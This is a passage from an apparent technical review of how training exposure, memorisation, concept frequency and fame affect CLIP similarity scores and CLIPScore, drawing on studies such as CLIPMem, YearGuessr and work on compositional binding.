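The gap of 0.029 would add about 0.07 to a CLIPScore, enough to reorder closely matched image generators. But "member" here means the pair was in Stable Diffusion's training data. Cha and colleagues identify the scorer only as the CLIP of Radford and colleagues, which suggests it is one of OpenAI's models. OpenAI trained those models on WebImageText, an unreleased dataset that could contain pairs from either group but cannot contain photographs that have never been online.

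The members' mean score of 0.2698 is a clue to which version of CLIP Cha and colleagues used. LAION-5B's English pairs were filtered with OpenAI's ViT-B/32, which had to score a pair at 0.28 or higher for it to be included. If the same model had scored the same images and captions, the members' mean could not have been below 0.28. Either Cha and colleagues used a different version of CLIP, or the images had changed, for example through cropping.

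Filtering could have created the gap, whichever version of CLIP computed the scores. Suppose the cosines in an unfiltered crawl follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.05 (invented figures). Dropping every pair below 0.28 leaves about a quarter of them, with a mean of 0.31. The model used for filtering would score these pairs 0.06 higher on average than a random sample from the same crawl, even without having trained on any of them. A different version of CLIP would still show a gap, but a smaller one, because its scores correlate only partly with those of the filtering model.

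The non-members in LAION-MI had passed only the filter for other languages, which scored their captions before machine translation. Any translation mistakes would lower the match between caption and picture.

Cha and colleagues also removed the gap by dividing the range of similarities into 20 bins and discarding pairs until each bin held as many members as non-members. The AUC fell to 0.503, which is practically chance. But matching the groups on their scores makes those scores equal by construction. This result is not evidence against an exposure effect, because it would have been the same whether or not training had raised every member's cosine by 0.029.

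They matched the groups to stop differences in CLIP similarity from helping attacks on Stable Diffusion. In one check, they ran SD-MIA, an attack that generates images from reworded captions and uses CLIP to compare them with the original picture. It separated members from the matched non-members with an AUC of 0.571, and the matched non-members from the discarded ones with an AUC of 0.635. Neither group of non-members was in Stable Diffusion's training data, so a difference in content alone produced a larger gap than membership did.

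### Training with and without the same pair

Comparing different pairs always carries this risk. A stronger design scores the same pair with two models, one that trained on it and one that did not. The picture, the caption and any filter they passed through are then the same for both scores.

Jayaraman, Guo and Chaudhuri used an early version of this approach for vision-language models in 2024, under the name déjà vu memorisation. Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues (2025), in *Captured by Captions*, describe the test. It takes the text vector of a training caption, finds the closest images in a separate public collection, and measures how many of the objects in the original training picture also appear in those images:

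overlap = (objects in the training picture that the retrieved images also contain) / (objects in the training picture)

Suppose a caption mentions only a man on a bicycle, but the training picture also shows a red umbrella. If the caption retrieves pictures with umbrellas, its vector may contain details that the model learned from that picture. Bicycles and umbrellas may also often occur together, so the test uses models trained on separate sets of data to look for overlap beyond such ordinary associations. The test also depends on software that detects the objects correctly and on a public collection that resembles the training data. Its main limitation for studying the exposure effect is that it uses only the order of the cosines, so it can show that a model has memorised details of a picture, but not how much the pair's own score has risen.

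CLIPMem, which Wang and colleagues introduced in the same paper, works with the cosines directly. It first gives a model f an alignment score for an image I and its caption T:

A(f, I, T) = cos_f(I, T) − average of cos_f(I, t) − average of cos_f(i, T)

The averages are over unrelated texts t and unrelated images i that neither model trained on. If g is a model that did not train on the pair, then

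CLIPMem(I, T) = A(f, I, T) − A(g, I, T)

An easy pair gets a high alignment score from any good model, so a high score alone proves little. Subtracting g's score removes the part that comes from the pair being easy.

Training two models for every pair would take too much compute, so Wang and colleagues tested 5,000 candidate pairs at once. Each model trained on 70,000 pairs from COCO, 100 times over. Most of the pairs were the same for both models, but f also trained on the 5,000 candidates and g on 5,000 other pairs instead. The candidates had an average CLIPMem of 0.438 with ViT-Base and 0.457 with ViT-Large. The pairs that only g had trained on got negative scores, as expected. Pairs that both models had trained on scored about the same as pairs that neither had seen, because the subtraction removes whatever the two models have in common.

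This is much better evidence than a comparison of two datasets, because both models were tested on the same pairs. Training on a pair makes its image and caption fit together better, relative to unrelated images and captions. Wang and colleagues divided every score by the range between the highest and lowest scores in the dataset, so that the results would lie between −1 and 1. The average of 0.438 therefore cannot be converted back to a difference in cosine.

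CLIPMem can also rise when the pair's own cosine hardly changes. Suppose the pair's cosine is 0.32 with f and 0.30 with g, and the average cosines with unrelated texts and with unrelated images are both 0.10 with f and 0.13 with g (invented figures). The alignment scores are 0.12 and 0.04, so CLIPMem before rescaling is 0.08. Only 0.02 of this comes from the cosine that a CLIPScore would use, and the other 0.06 comes from the lower average cosines with unrelated texts and images. Conversely, if training raised an image's cosine with every text by the same amount, the pair's CLIPScore would rise but CLIPMem would not change.

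The same group extended the method to models that handle sound and video. Wang, Boenisch and colleagues (2026), in *MultiMem*, put the vectors for one sample, each scaled to length 1, into the rows of a matrix Φ and define its consistency as

C(x) = ½ (sum of all entries of Φₓ Φₓᵀ) − ½ (average over unrelated samples h of the sum of all entries of Φₓ Φₕᵀ)

MultiMem is the difference in C between a model trained on the sample and one that was not. For a model with only images and text, the first term of C reduces to 1 plus the cosine of the pair. The second term is half the sum of four average similarities, which compare the sample's image and text with unrelated images and texts. Like CLIPMem, MultiMem therefore depends only partly on the change in the pair's own cosine.

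The models in this study also trained on small collections: COCO for the image–text model, captioned clips from MSR-VTT for the models with video, and city sounds from UrbanSound8K for AudioCLIP. In one check, the average MultiMem stayed between 0.405 and 0.409 as the number of candidate samples rose from 500 to 1,500. For AudioCLIP, measuring all three kinds of data together separated the candidates from the shared samples better than CLIPMem did with images and text alone.

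Scale is the main reason for caution about both metrics. OpenAI's CLIP trained on about 5,700 times as many pairs as the COCO models and went through them 32 times instead of 100, so it had far less opportunity to fit any single pair. Results from Dubiński and colleagues suggest how much this could matter, although they tested Stable Diffusion, not CLIP. After they fine-tuned the model on 633 Pokémon images, a simple attack flagged 80.9% of those images as training data at a 1% false-positive rate. The same attack flagged 1.9% of the training images in LAION-MI when they used the model without fine-tuning.

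In one larger training run, Wang and colleagues trained two models on about 7 million pairs from YFCC100M, a collection of captioned photographs and videos from the web, and showed each pair only once. The average CLIPMem was 0.425, close to the 0.438 for COCO. This suggests that a model can memorise a pair to some degree after seeing it once, although the dataset was far smaller than CLIP's.

### The most memorised pairs are odd or badly captioned

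CLIPMem also shows which pairs a model memorises most. The most memorised COCO pairs had vague or plainly wrong captions, such as "A person is taken in this very picture" and "I am unable to see an image above". The least memorised had clear pictures and precise captions, such as a yellow and blue fire hydrant surrounded by leaves, or a street sign whose name the caption gives. In the YFCC models, one of the most memorised captions was just a person's name followed by "Sent from my Palm Pre".

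Wang and colleagues confirmed the pattern by shuffling the captions of 500 of the 5,000 candidates. The mismatched pairs had an average CLIPMem of 0.586, compared with 0.440 for the candidates with correct captions. The MultiMem study found a similar pattern in models trained on more kinds of data, which most strongly memorised samples whose sound, pictures and text were only weakly related.

A model can match a picture of a fire hydrant with an accurate caption using what it learned from other hydrants, so training on that particular pair adds little. It can match a picture with an unrelated caption only by learning that pair. Memorisation is defined by how much the pair itself adds, so it is higher for pairs that the model could not match using the rest of the data.

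A heavily memorised pair therefore need not have a high score. Training might raise the cosine of a badly captioned pair from 0.12 to 0.20 and that of a well-captioned pair from 0.30 to 0.31 (these numbers are also invented). The first pair is much more memorised, but the second still scores far higher. In the same paper, Wang and colleagues removed pairs from the training data, retrained the model, and measured how well its image vectors worked for classifying ImageNet pictures. Removing a small number of the most memorised pairs helped more than removing the same number of pairs with the lowest cosines, so the two sets of pairs must have differed.

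Memorised content and famous content also probably overlap little. COCO can't be used to test this directly, because its captions mostly describe ordinary scenes without naming anyone. But a clear portrait of Muhammad Ali captioned with his name resembles the least memorised pairs more than the most memorised ones. A model trained without this portrait could still learn his face and name from other portraits, and would probably give it a similar score to a model trained with it. If portraits of Ali score higher than equally accurate portraits of a local boxer, the more likely cause is how often Ali appears in the data, and a method that leaves out one portrait at a time would not detect this effect.

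The same applies to exact copies. If a photograph has 1,000 copies in the training data, like the heavily duplicated images Webster and colleagues found in LAION, then leaving one copy out of g's training data still leaves 999, and g's cosine for the photograph will be almost the same as f's. CLIPMem would then be close to zero even if the copies together had raised the cosine a great deal. To measure the effect of the copies, an experiment would have to train one model with none of them and others with, say, 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, and compare the cosines.

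The CLIPMem experiments do not vary the number of copies in this way. Their closest comparison is between COCO, where the model was trained on each pair 100 times, and YFCC, where it was trained on each pair once. Wang and colleagues interpret the lower average for YFCC as a sign that repetition increases memorisation. However, the two runs also differ in their pictures, captions and number of different pairs, and each average is expressed as a fraction of its own dataset's range. The difference of 0.013 between the averages therefore cannot show whether a pair's cosine rises with repetition, or by how much.

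## Frequent and famous subjects

Some researchers study what a model gains from training on many photographs of one subject by counting how often the subject appears in the training data and comparing that count with CLIP's accuracy. Others use fame as a stand-in for the count. Nearly all of them record whether the model gives the right answer, but very few record the score it gives that answer.

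### Counting concepts in captions and pictures

Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, made the broadest count. They took 4,029 concepts from 27 test datasets, using the class names from 17 classification tests and the nouns from two sets of captions and eight sets of prompts for image generators. For example, they took "man" and "hat" from the caption "A man is wearing a hat". The classification tests cover subjects such as birds, cars, dishes and aircraft, not named people, so the study provides evidence about concept frequency but little about fame.

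To search the captions, they reduced each word to its dictionary form and indexed the captions by these forms. For a multi-word concept, such as "tropical kingbird", they kept the captions that contained all of the words, even if the words were not adjacent. To search the pictures, they used RAM++, an image-tagging model, to check every picture for every concept. A pair counted towards a concept's frequency only if the concept appeared in both the caption and the picture.

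Udandarao and colleagues checked for each concept in both the caption and the picture because captions often mention things that the picture doesn't show. In YFCC-15M, a collection of Flickr photographs, the picture and caption had no concept in common in 36% of pairs. In LAION-400M the figure was 5%, perhaps because LAION had already used CLIP to remove poorly matched pairs. The counts depend on how well RAM++, the image tagger, recognises each concept, and it may miss rare things more often than common ones. But the main result also held when they counted from captions alone or pictures alone.

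### Accuracy and the logarithm of frequency

They compared these counts with the performance of ten CLIP models, each trained on one of four public collections holding between 3 million and 400 million pairs. "Zero-shot" accuracy means accuracy on a test for which the model had no specific training. On average it followed a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of concept frequency:

accuracy ≈ a + b × log(frequency)

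Here a and b are constants that differ between models and tests. Under this relation, each tenfold increase in frequency adds the same number of percentage points to accuracy. Going from 100 pairs to 1,000 helps as much as going from 100,000 to a million, so steady gains in accuracy require exponentially more data. The same pattern appeared in retrieval, where the model finds the picture that belongs to a caption or the reverse, and in 24 image generators, which brings the total to 34 models. In some plots, performance dipped slightly for the most frequent concepts.

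Udandarao and colleagues tested whether near-copies of the test images could explain the trend, since a frequent concept is more likely to have training pictures that closely resemble the test pictures. They removed the 50 million pairs most similar to the test sets from a collection of 200 million LAION pairs, then trained a CLIP model on the rest. Accuracy dropped considerably, but the straight-line trend remained, so memorised near-copies are unlikely to account for all of it.

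The other test used SynthCI-30M, a set of 30 million synthetic image–text pairs whose concepts are distributed differently from those on the web. Models trained on it showed the same relation. This is evidence against the objection that concepts rare on the web are just harder to recognise, but it is not conclusive, because image generators may also depict those concepts badly. When Udandarao and colleagues prompted three Stable Diffusion models for rare concepts, the models often produced the wrong thing, including for the ocarina (a small wind instrument) and the chuck-will's-widow (a bird).

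They also built a test, *Let It Wag!*, from 290 of the least frequent concepts, with 130,000 pictures they checked by hand. The 40 CLIP models they tried scored up to 20 percentage points lower on it than on ImageNet. But the list includes wormsnakes and tropical kingbirds, and telling one snake or bird species from another is difficult however many pictures a model was trained on. The drop therefore reflects both how rare the subjects are and how hard they are to tell apart.

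### Replications and a dispute

*Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) extended the finding from single objects to combinations. It tested CLIP on pictures containing objects that appeared separately in the training data but never together. How often the individual objects appeared in that data still predicted how well CLIP retrieved the pictures, across models of different sizes and training sets.

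*Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) measured how strongly pairs of concepts are associated in the training captions, using pointwise mutual information between the two words. On artificial images of such pairs, CLIP's accuracy was 18 percentage points higher for strongly associated pairs than for weakly associated ones, and the correlation between association and accuracy was 0.99. A common object in an unusual pairing is therefore harder for CLIP to recognise than the object's own frequency would suggest.

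Wen and colleagues, however, found only a weak correlation between CLIP's accuracy on individual ImageNet classes and how often each class appeared in LAION-400M and in a MetaCLIP collection of the same size. The correlation was also weak on ImageNetV2, a newer set of pictures for the same classes. The frequent classes included T-shirts, mobile phones and geese. The rare ones were mostly species, such as the barn spider and a fungus called the earth star, and the models did well on some of them.

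The two results are less contradictory than they look, because Udandarao and colleagues averaged over groups of concepts with similar frequencies before drawing their lines, which removes most of the scatter. For example, if the correlation between log frequency and accuracy is only 0.2 across single classes, frequency accounts for 4% of the variation in accuracy. Averaging the classes in groups of 100 with similar frequencies cancels out most of the other 96% and raises the correlation to about 0.9. Average accuracy can therefore follow frequency closely even when frequency is a poor guide to any one class.

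Another difference is that Wen and colleagues used only ImageNet, while Udandarao and colleagues pooled 17 tests of very different difficulty. CIFAR-10, for example, involves sorting images into ten everyday categories such as "ship" or "frog", while FGVCAircraft requires identifying the exact variant of an aircraft. The rare concepts in the pool may come disproportionately from the hard tests, which would steepen the trend line. Frequency seems to help on average, but the pooled trend probably overstates how much it helps one subject compared with another of the same kind.

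### Recognising people

People's names are arbitrary labels, so they should show the effect of exposure more clearly than the names of birds or aircraft do. OpenAI's celebrity test shows that CLIP learned to link many names with faces, but it does not compare more famous celebrities with less famous ones.

Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2022), in *Does CLIP Know My Face?*, used this ability to test whether a person was in the training data. In their identity inference attack, the attacker shows CLIP several photographs of the same person and has it choose from a wide range of possible names. If CLIP picks the right one, the attacker concludes that the training data included the person. The paper reports that the attack identifies people from the training data with very high accuracy. The photographs need not come from the training data, so the attack detects exposure to the person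 rather than memorisation of a particular image. It does not measure the effect of additional pictures of someone already in the training data.

*Benchmarking Vision Language Models on German Factual Data* (Peinl and Tischler, 2025) comes closer to measuring differences in fame, because it compares how often models can name German and international celebrities. It tested generative vision-language models, which take a picture and a question and write an answer. The international set included Beyoncé and Usain Bolt, and the German set included the singer Helene Fischer and the footballer Toni Kroos. The best model named the international celebrities in up to 93% of cases, but no model named more than 18% of the German ones.

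Two of the models, Molmo and Phi-3.5-vision, use CLIP's ViT-L/14 as their image encoder, although these results are not CLIP scores. With English questions, Molmo named 62% of the international celebrities and 3% of the German ones, and Phi-3.5-vision named 69% and 2%. The failure to name German celebrities could come from the CLIP encoder, the language model attached to it, or the training that joined them. Asking the questions in German made little difference, which suggests that the language of the question was not the problem.

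Averaged over the models, the gap was 56 percentage points for celebrities and 41 for sights. There was no consistent gap for cars, and German manufacturers sell the same cars all over the world. There was also no gap for supermarket products, since a model can read the name off the packet. The models thus did worst when a subject was known mainly in Germany and the picture contained no text identifying it.

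Peinl and Tischler had no human comparison, and they concede that even Germans might not know every celebrity in the German set. They also didn't count training pictures, so the gap is evidence about fame. To test whether models do better on widely available images, they added a public collection of celebrity photographs that the models might have trained on. PaliGemma2 recognised 63% of these, compared with 38% of the photographs Peinl and Tischler had gathered themselves, and two other models did slightly better on the public photographs. Several did much worse, possibly because the public photographs were only 256 pixels wide. For most of the models, who was in the picture mattered more than whether the picture came from a well-known dataset.

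### Dating buildings and describing paintings

The largest study of fame, which used photographs of buildings, found that accuracy changed with fame in opposite directions for CLIP and the generative models. In *Beyond Memorization*, Szu-Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) built YearGuessr, a dataset of photographs of 55,546 buildings in 157 countries, collected from Wikipedia and Wikimedia Commons. It also includes each building's construction year and one year of page views. Models had to estimate the construction year from the photograph, and an answer within five years counted as correct.

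The paper's headline result is an advantage of up to 34% on famous buildings. This figure is a difference in percentage points and comes from one model, Gemini 2.0 Flash. The table compares buildings that have fewer than 100 page views with buildings that have more than 100,000.

| Model | Type | Correct, under 100 views | Correct, over 100,000 views | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
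| CLIP without further training | CLIP-based | 13.5% | 8.0% | −5.6 |
| GeoCLIP | CLIP-based | 24.4% | 19.2% | −5.2 |
| NumCLIP | CLIP-based | 21.7% | 11.8% | −9.9 |
| YearCLIP | CLIP-based | 20.2% | 12.4% | −7.8 |
| ViT-B/16 | Image-only | 15.8% | 6.8% | −9.0 |
| ConvNeXt-B | Image-only | 16.6% | 12.7% | −3.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Generative | 24.2% | 58.4% | +34.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Generative | 26.8% | 43.4% | +16.6 |
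| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | Generative | 16.9% | 34.2% | +17.4 |

All four CLIP-based models did worse on famous buildings, and so did the image-only models, which have no text encoder. Szu-Tu and colleagues suggest that landmarks are harder to date because they mix styles and have often been renovated. Age may also contribute if landmarks tend to be older. Without further training, CLIP missed by an average of 229 years for buildings from 1000 to 1150 and 54 years for those built after 1950.

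The famous group is also small. Its percentages for the models whose results did not vary between runs are all multiples of 1/113, which implies about 113 test buildings. CLIP therefore dated nine of them correctly. Its deficit of 5.6 points could be due to chance, but Gemini's advantage of 34 points is far too large to be explained that way.

The task also gives CLIP little opportunity to benefit from a building's fame. A generative model can recognise the Eiffel Tower and then recall from its training text that the tower opened in 1889. CLIP has to match the photograph with a date or period directly, and web captions of the tower probably give its name far more often than its year of construction. CLIP might therefore give "the Eiffel Tower" an unusually high score and still get the date wrong. YearGuessr is good evidence that several generative models have learned more about famous buildings,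 but it reveals hardly anything about how CLIP scores a famous building against its own name.

There is even less evidence on fame for paintings. *Does CLIP perceive art the same way we do?* (Asperti, Tonetti and colleagues, 2025) tested CLIP on 1,521 works from the National Gallery of Art in Washington. The ViT-L/14 model with larger input images ranked the right description first for 81% of the works, but the right style first for only 46%. A language model had shortened the descriptions, with instructions to keep the subject, style and period, and one example in the paper also includes the painter's name, Van Gogh. Such a name may help CLIP more when the painter is famous, but the paper did not compare famous works with obscure ones.

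### Drawing famous places and faces

Image and video generators do the reverse task, producing the appearance of a named subject. Their results for places differ from those for faces.

Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Are Video Generation Models Geographically Fair?*, used OpenAI's video generator Sora 2 to make short clips of 500 tourist attractions and compared their frames with a real photograph of each place. An attraction's page views were only weakly related to how faithful its clips were, with a rank correlation of 0.23 when people judged the match and between 0.10 and 0.25 for three automatic measures. Liu and Zhang concluded that Sora 2's visual knowledge depends little on how popular an attraction is.

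The prompts make this a weak test of what the model had learned in training. A language model wrote three to six sentences about each reference photograph, covering the architecture, surroundings, viewpoint and light. From such a description, a generator can produce a fair likeness of a temple that was not in its training data. Liu and Zhang repeated the test with one-sentence prompts for 50 attractions, and the scores fell only slightly, but those prompts summarised the same scenes.

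The paper also describes the regression slopes as close to zero, which is misleading because the slopes are evidently per single page view. The slope for human ratings was 0.00000539, so 100,000 extra views are associated with a rating about half a point higher on a scale from 0 to 5. Popularity left most of the variation unexplained, but the most famous attractions may still have had a noticeable advantage.

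Alper, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *NAMESAKES*, found a clearer effect for faces. They chose 1,269 people with Wikipedia pages, from very famous to obscure, and had four image generators draw each person from a prompt that gave the name. They then used a face-recognition model to measure how closely the drawn faces resembled a real photograph of the person. Resemblance correlated with the logarithm of page views at 0.36 to 0.53, depending on the generator, so page views accounted for 13% to 28% of the variation.

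Alper and colleagues also paired each person's name with a similar invented one, such as "Jolie Fuster" for Jodie Foster. They tried to tell real names from invented ones using only the generated faces, reasoning that a name the model had learned should produce the same distinctive face every time. This worked well for Stable Diffusion XL, with an AUC of 0.95 among the more famous half of the names. For the least famous tenth, it was close to chance in all four generators, so the faces generated for obscure real people were hard to distinguish from those generated for invented people. Alper and colleagues call the recognised names "memorised", but a generator could learn a famous face from many photographs without memorising any one of them.

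The prompts explain part of the difference between the two studies, since Sora 2 received a description of each place and the image generators received little more than a name. The subjects probably matter too, because a description can convey much of what a cathedral looks like but rarely enough to produce a particular person's face. This fits the earlier expectation that exposure matters most when a name is an arbitrary label.

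### What accuracy says about the raw score

Better recognition of famous or frequent subjects need not mean higher cosines. CLIP names a picture correctly when the right text scores higher than every wrong one:

cos(image, right text) − highest cos(image, wrong text) > 0

Exposure could make this difference positive by raising the right text's cosine, lowering the wrong texts' cosines, or both. CLIPScore uses only the cosine with the text it is given. The table uses invented figures to show that a subject's accuracy and CLIPScore do not always rise together.

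| What exposure does | Cosine with the right name | Highest cosine with a wrong name | Named correctly? | CLIPScore for the right name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (obscure subject) | 0.24 | 0.25 | No | 0.60 |
| Raises the right name | 0.28 | 0.25 | Yes | 0.70 |
| Lowers the wrong names | 0.24 | 0.21 | Yes | 0.60 |
| Raises every name equally | 0.28 | 0.29 | No | 0.70 |

An accuracy test cannot distinguish the second row from the third, although only the second has a higher CLIPScore. It also misses the rise in score in the fourth row, where the answer stays wrong. Accuracy also depends on the wrong answers offered. In OpenAI's celebrity test, CLIP's accuracy fell from 59.2% to 43.3% when the number of candidate names rose from 100 to 1,000, although adding names cannot change the cosine between a photograph and its correct name. In one of Asperti and colleagues' examples, CLIP labelled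 a Post-Impressionist painting "Academic" because the cosine was 0.171 for "Academic" and 0.167 for the correct label. That difference of 0.004 made the answer wrong, but it would change a CLIPScore by only 0.01.

Castro, Ignat and Mihalcea (2023), in *Scalable Performance Analysis for Vision-Language Models*, came closer to the question by looking at the scores themselves. They used SVO-Probes, a set of more than 48,000 image–sentence pairs. Each sentence comes with a picture that matches it and another that differs in the subject, the verb or the object. If the sentence is about a girl sitting on grass, the mismatching picture might show dogs sitting on grass. They computed the score for both pictures with OpenAI's ViT-L/14 and took the difference:

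D = score with the matching picture − score with the mismatching picture

They then counted how often the words that applied to both pictures, "sit" and "grass" in this example, occurred in about 13 million LAION captions. When these words were more frequent, scores were higher for both matching and mismatching pictures. The difference D hardly changed, so CLIP was no better at telling the right picture from the wrong one. This is the pattern in the table's last row.

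This is the most direct evidence so far that the raw score varies with frequency, but it is only a correlation. Frequent words may occur in sentences about subjects that score higher for other reasons. Concrete words, for instance, were also associated with higher scores for both pictures. When both pictures involved food, the average score was 0.042 higher for the matching picture and 0.050 higher for the mismatching one. These are probably raw cosines, and if so, a change of subject matter alone can shift scores by more than twice the spread among the five closely matched generators in the ImageReward comparison. Castro and colleagues also counted words in LAION in place of OpenAI's unreleased data, and studied ordinary words, not the names of famous people.

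Their comparison holds the sentence fixed and varies the picture, so any advantage a sentence has with every picture cancels out of D, but that advantage remains when CLIP chooses between several texts for one picture. If frequent class names had higher cosines with all pictures, CLIP would choose them too often, and its accuracy on frequent classes would rise even though it recognised them no better. Wen and colleagues found that the number of images CLIP assigns to an ImageNet class is almost unrelated to the class's frequency, which is evidence against a large advantage of this kind. The two findings can both be right, since one concerns whole sentences and the other short class names, but together they make it risky to assume that frequent words raise the scores of every kind of text.

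Udandarao and colleagues also used raw CLIP scores, but only for pictures made by the 24 image generators. These scores rose with the logarithm of concept frequency in the generators' training data, as did human ratings of how well the pictures matched their prompts. At least part of the rise therefore seems to reflect better pictures. CLIP's own exposure could also have raised the scores, because a concept that is common in one web collection tends to be common in others. Concept frequencies in the four collections used for the CLIP models had correlations of 0.63 to 0.97 with each other. Separating the two causes would require comparing CLIP scores for frequent and rare concepts among pictures that people had rated equally faithful to their prompts.

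## Images and subjects the model has never seen

Even rare concepts usually appear in some of CLIP's 400 million training pairs, but people also use CLIP to score content that appears in none. A family's unpublished photograph of their dog is a new image of a familiar subject. A purple dog beside a green bus is a new combination of familiar parts. A drawing made of a few coloured rectangles may be in a style missing from the training data. A private person, or a phone released after OpenAI gathered its data, is a new subject. *CREPE* (2023), a benchmark for vision-language models, has separate test sets for two of these cases, unseen "compounds" and unseen "atoms", the single parts that make up a compound.

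Absence from the training data can cause CLIP to score a worse match above a better one. It can also cause new content to score lower or higher than familiar content that matches its text equally well. Most studies test only whether CLIP ranks matches correctly.

| What is absent | Effect on the ranking | Effect on the level |
|---|---|---|
| The photograph | Little or none | No measurement |
| The combination | Worse when the score must show which attribute belongs to which object | No measurement |
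| The style | Worse in some cases, adequate in others | Not always low |
| The subject | Poor for names, adequate for general descriptions | No measurement |

### New photographs of familiar things

The cleanest case is the CLIPScore paper's test on 250 unpublished personal photographs, in which CLIPScore agreed with the human majority 86% of the time. However, always choosing the caption from one source would have done nearly as well. One caption in each pair came from a Microsoft service and the other from an older research model, and the judges, who were three of the paper's authors, preferred Microsoft's caption 81% of the time. CLIPScore therefore beat a rule of always choosing Microsoft's caption by only about 5 percentage points, or roughly 12 photographs. CLIPScore was not told which system wrote each caption, but it may have favoured Microsoft's style regardless of the picture. Scoring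 the same captions against shuffled pictures would have tested this, and Hessel and colleagues ran that kind of check in a separate test on clip art.

Nothing suggests that CLIPScore ranks captions less accurately for unpublished personal photographs. On Pascal-50S, a public set of captioned photographs, it chose the caption that people preferred in 70.4% of pairs of machine-written captions. CLIP may have been trained on those photographs, yet CLIPScore did worse on them than on the personal ones. The comparison is loose because the judges for Pascal-50S saw a reference caption instead of the picture.

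Both tests compare two captions for the same image, so neither can detect a change in the overall level of scores. The paper doesn't report the average score for the personal photographs. Comparing it with the average for similar online photographs, captioned by the same two systems, could have shown such a change.

A photograph that is not in the training data may still have a near-copy there. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) removed such near-copies and retrained CLIP to examine their effect. They measured the similarity of two images by the cosine between their CLIP vectors. On ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of drawings, a model trained on LAION-400M correctly classified 35% of drawings whose nearest training image had a similarity of 0.38, and up to 69% of those with a near-copy in the training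 data.

That comparison doesn't show that the near-copies caused the difference, because typical drawings are both easier to recognise and more likely to have close neighbours. To test this better, the researchers took a deduplicated version of LAION with about 200 million images and added ImageNet's training pictures. For each test image, they found the most similar picture in ImageNet's training set and deleted every LAION image that was more similar to the test image than that picture was. They did this separately for six tests, training a ViT-B/32 from scratch each time.

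| Test | LAION images removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Sketch (drawings) | 8.34 million | 50.2% | 44.8% |
| ImageNet-R (artistic and other renditions) | 5.74 million | 72.9% | 69.5% |
| ImageNet validation set | 0.38 million | 68.7% | 68.6% |
| ImageNetV2 (newer photographs) | 0.27 million | 59.7% | 59.8% |
| ObjectNet (unusual views and positions) | 0.27 million | 44.0% | 43.7% |
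| ImageNet-A (deliberately hard photographs) | 0.14 million | 23.3% | 23.0% |

Only the first two drops are clearly larger than the noise. For example, ObjectNet accuracy rose by 1.3 points in the run that removed images close to ImageNetV2, and the removal can hardly explain that rise. The loss of 5.4 points on drawings is real but modest. The retrained CLIP still reached 44.8% on the drawings, while Mayilvahanan and colleagues would expect about 14% from a model trained only on ImageNet with the same ImageNet accuracy. Most of CLIP's ability to recognise a new drawing therefore came from training images that were less similar to it.

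Mayilvahanan and colleagues keep the test images fixed and change only the training data, so their design could also measure any effect of exposure on the score. That would require computing cosine similarities between the same drawings and class names with both models, but they report only accuracy.

### New combinations of familiar parts

CLIP copes well with new combinations of familiar objects when it only has to recognise what is in the picture. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* tested retrieval on photographs from Flickr-1K and COCO. When CLIP had to find the photograph that matched a caption, 17% to 44% of the examples were new combinations, depending on the training collection. The right photograph was among the top ten about as often for these as for familiar combinations. The gap was slightly larger when CLIP had to find the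 caption that matched a photograph.

The paper predicts success on a combination from the geometric mean of its objects' frequencies:

f_avg = (f(o₁) × f(o₂) × … × f(oₙ))^(1/n)

Here f(oᵢ) is the number of training pairs that contain object i. If one object has a million pairs and another has 100, their geometric mean is 10,000, while their ordinary average is about 500,000. The rarer object keeps the geometric mean low, and adding more pictures of the common one raises it only slightly.

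*Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* found that CLIP was less accurate on weakly associated pairs of concepts, which seems to contradict this. But that study used artificial images, which can contain pairings that hardly anyone photographs. The retrieval test used real photographs and was more forgiving, since it counted a search as a success if any of the top ten results was correct.

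Finding a photograph of a dog and a bus also doesn't require binding, or attaching each attribute to the right object. A scorer that only detects "purple", "dog", "green" and "bus" would give the same score to a purple dog beside a green bus and a green dog beside a purple bus. *Does CLIP Bind Concepts?* (2022) found that CLIP did well on single phrases such as "red cube", where the picture has no second object to confuse with the first. In the settings that required binding, CLIP and the alternative text encoders in the study did no better than about chance.

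Peng, Uselis and colleagues, in *CLIP Models Generalize Less Than Compositional Benchmarks Suggest*, tested whether exposure to a binding affects CLIP's accuracy. They built synthetic data with three groups of test examples, whose bindings the model had seen in full, in part or not at all. Accuracy fell steadily from the fully seen group to the fully unseen one in all nine versions of CLIP they tried.

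Peng and colleagues also examined ARO VG-A, a benchmark in which the wrong caption swaps two attributes of the right one. They used COCO as a stand-in for the data that taught the models to align images with text. The bindings (attribute-object pairings) in the correct captions occurred in COCO 79.8% of the time, compared with 41.8% for the swapped captions. If these are shares of captions, a scorer that ignored the picture could choose the caption with a familiar binding, guess when both or neither had one, and be right 69% of the time (50% plus half of the 38-point difference). When the researchers kept only examples in which all or none of the bindings occurred in COCO, the models' leaderboard order changed.

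COCO is a small sample of what CLIP saw, so many bindings missing from COCO probably occur among CLIP's 400 million web pairs. The synthetic results are cleaner for this reason. The drop from seen to unseen bindings also appeared on the BiVLC and VisMin benchmarks, though with more noise.

Lack of exposure only partly explains CLIP's trouble with binding, or matching attributes to objects. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) learned a linear transformation for one of CLIP's two sets of vectors and left CLIP itself unchanged. On CLEVR, a set of computer-rendered scenes of simple shapes, the adjusted vectors matched attributes to objects with an accuracy of 0.95, compared with 0.58 for CLIP. The information about which object was which colour must already have been in CLIP's vectors, but the cosine similarity between the original vectors captured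 it poorly. The adjustment slightly reduced accuracy on ordinary object recognition.

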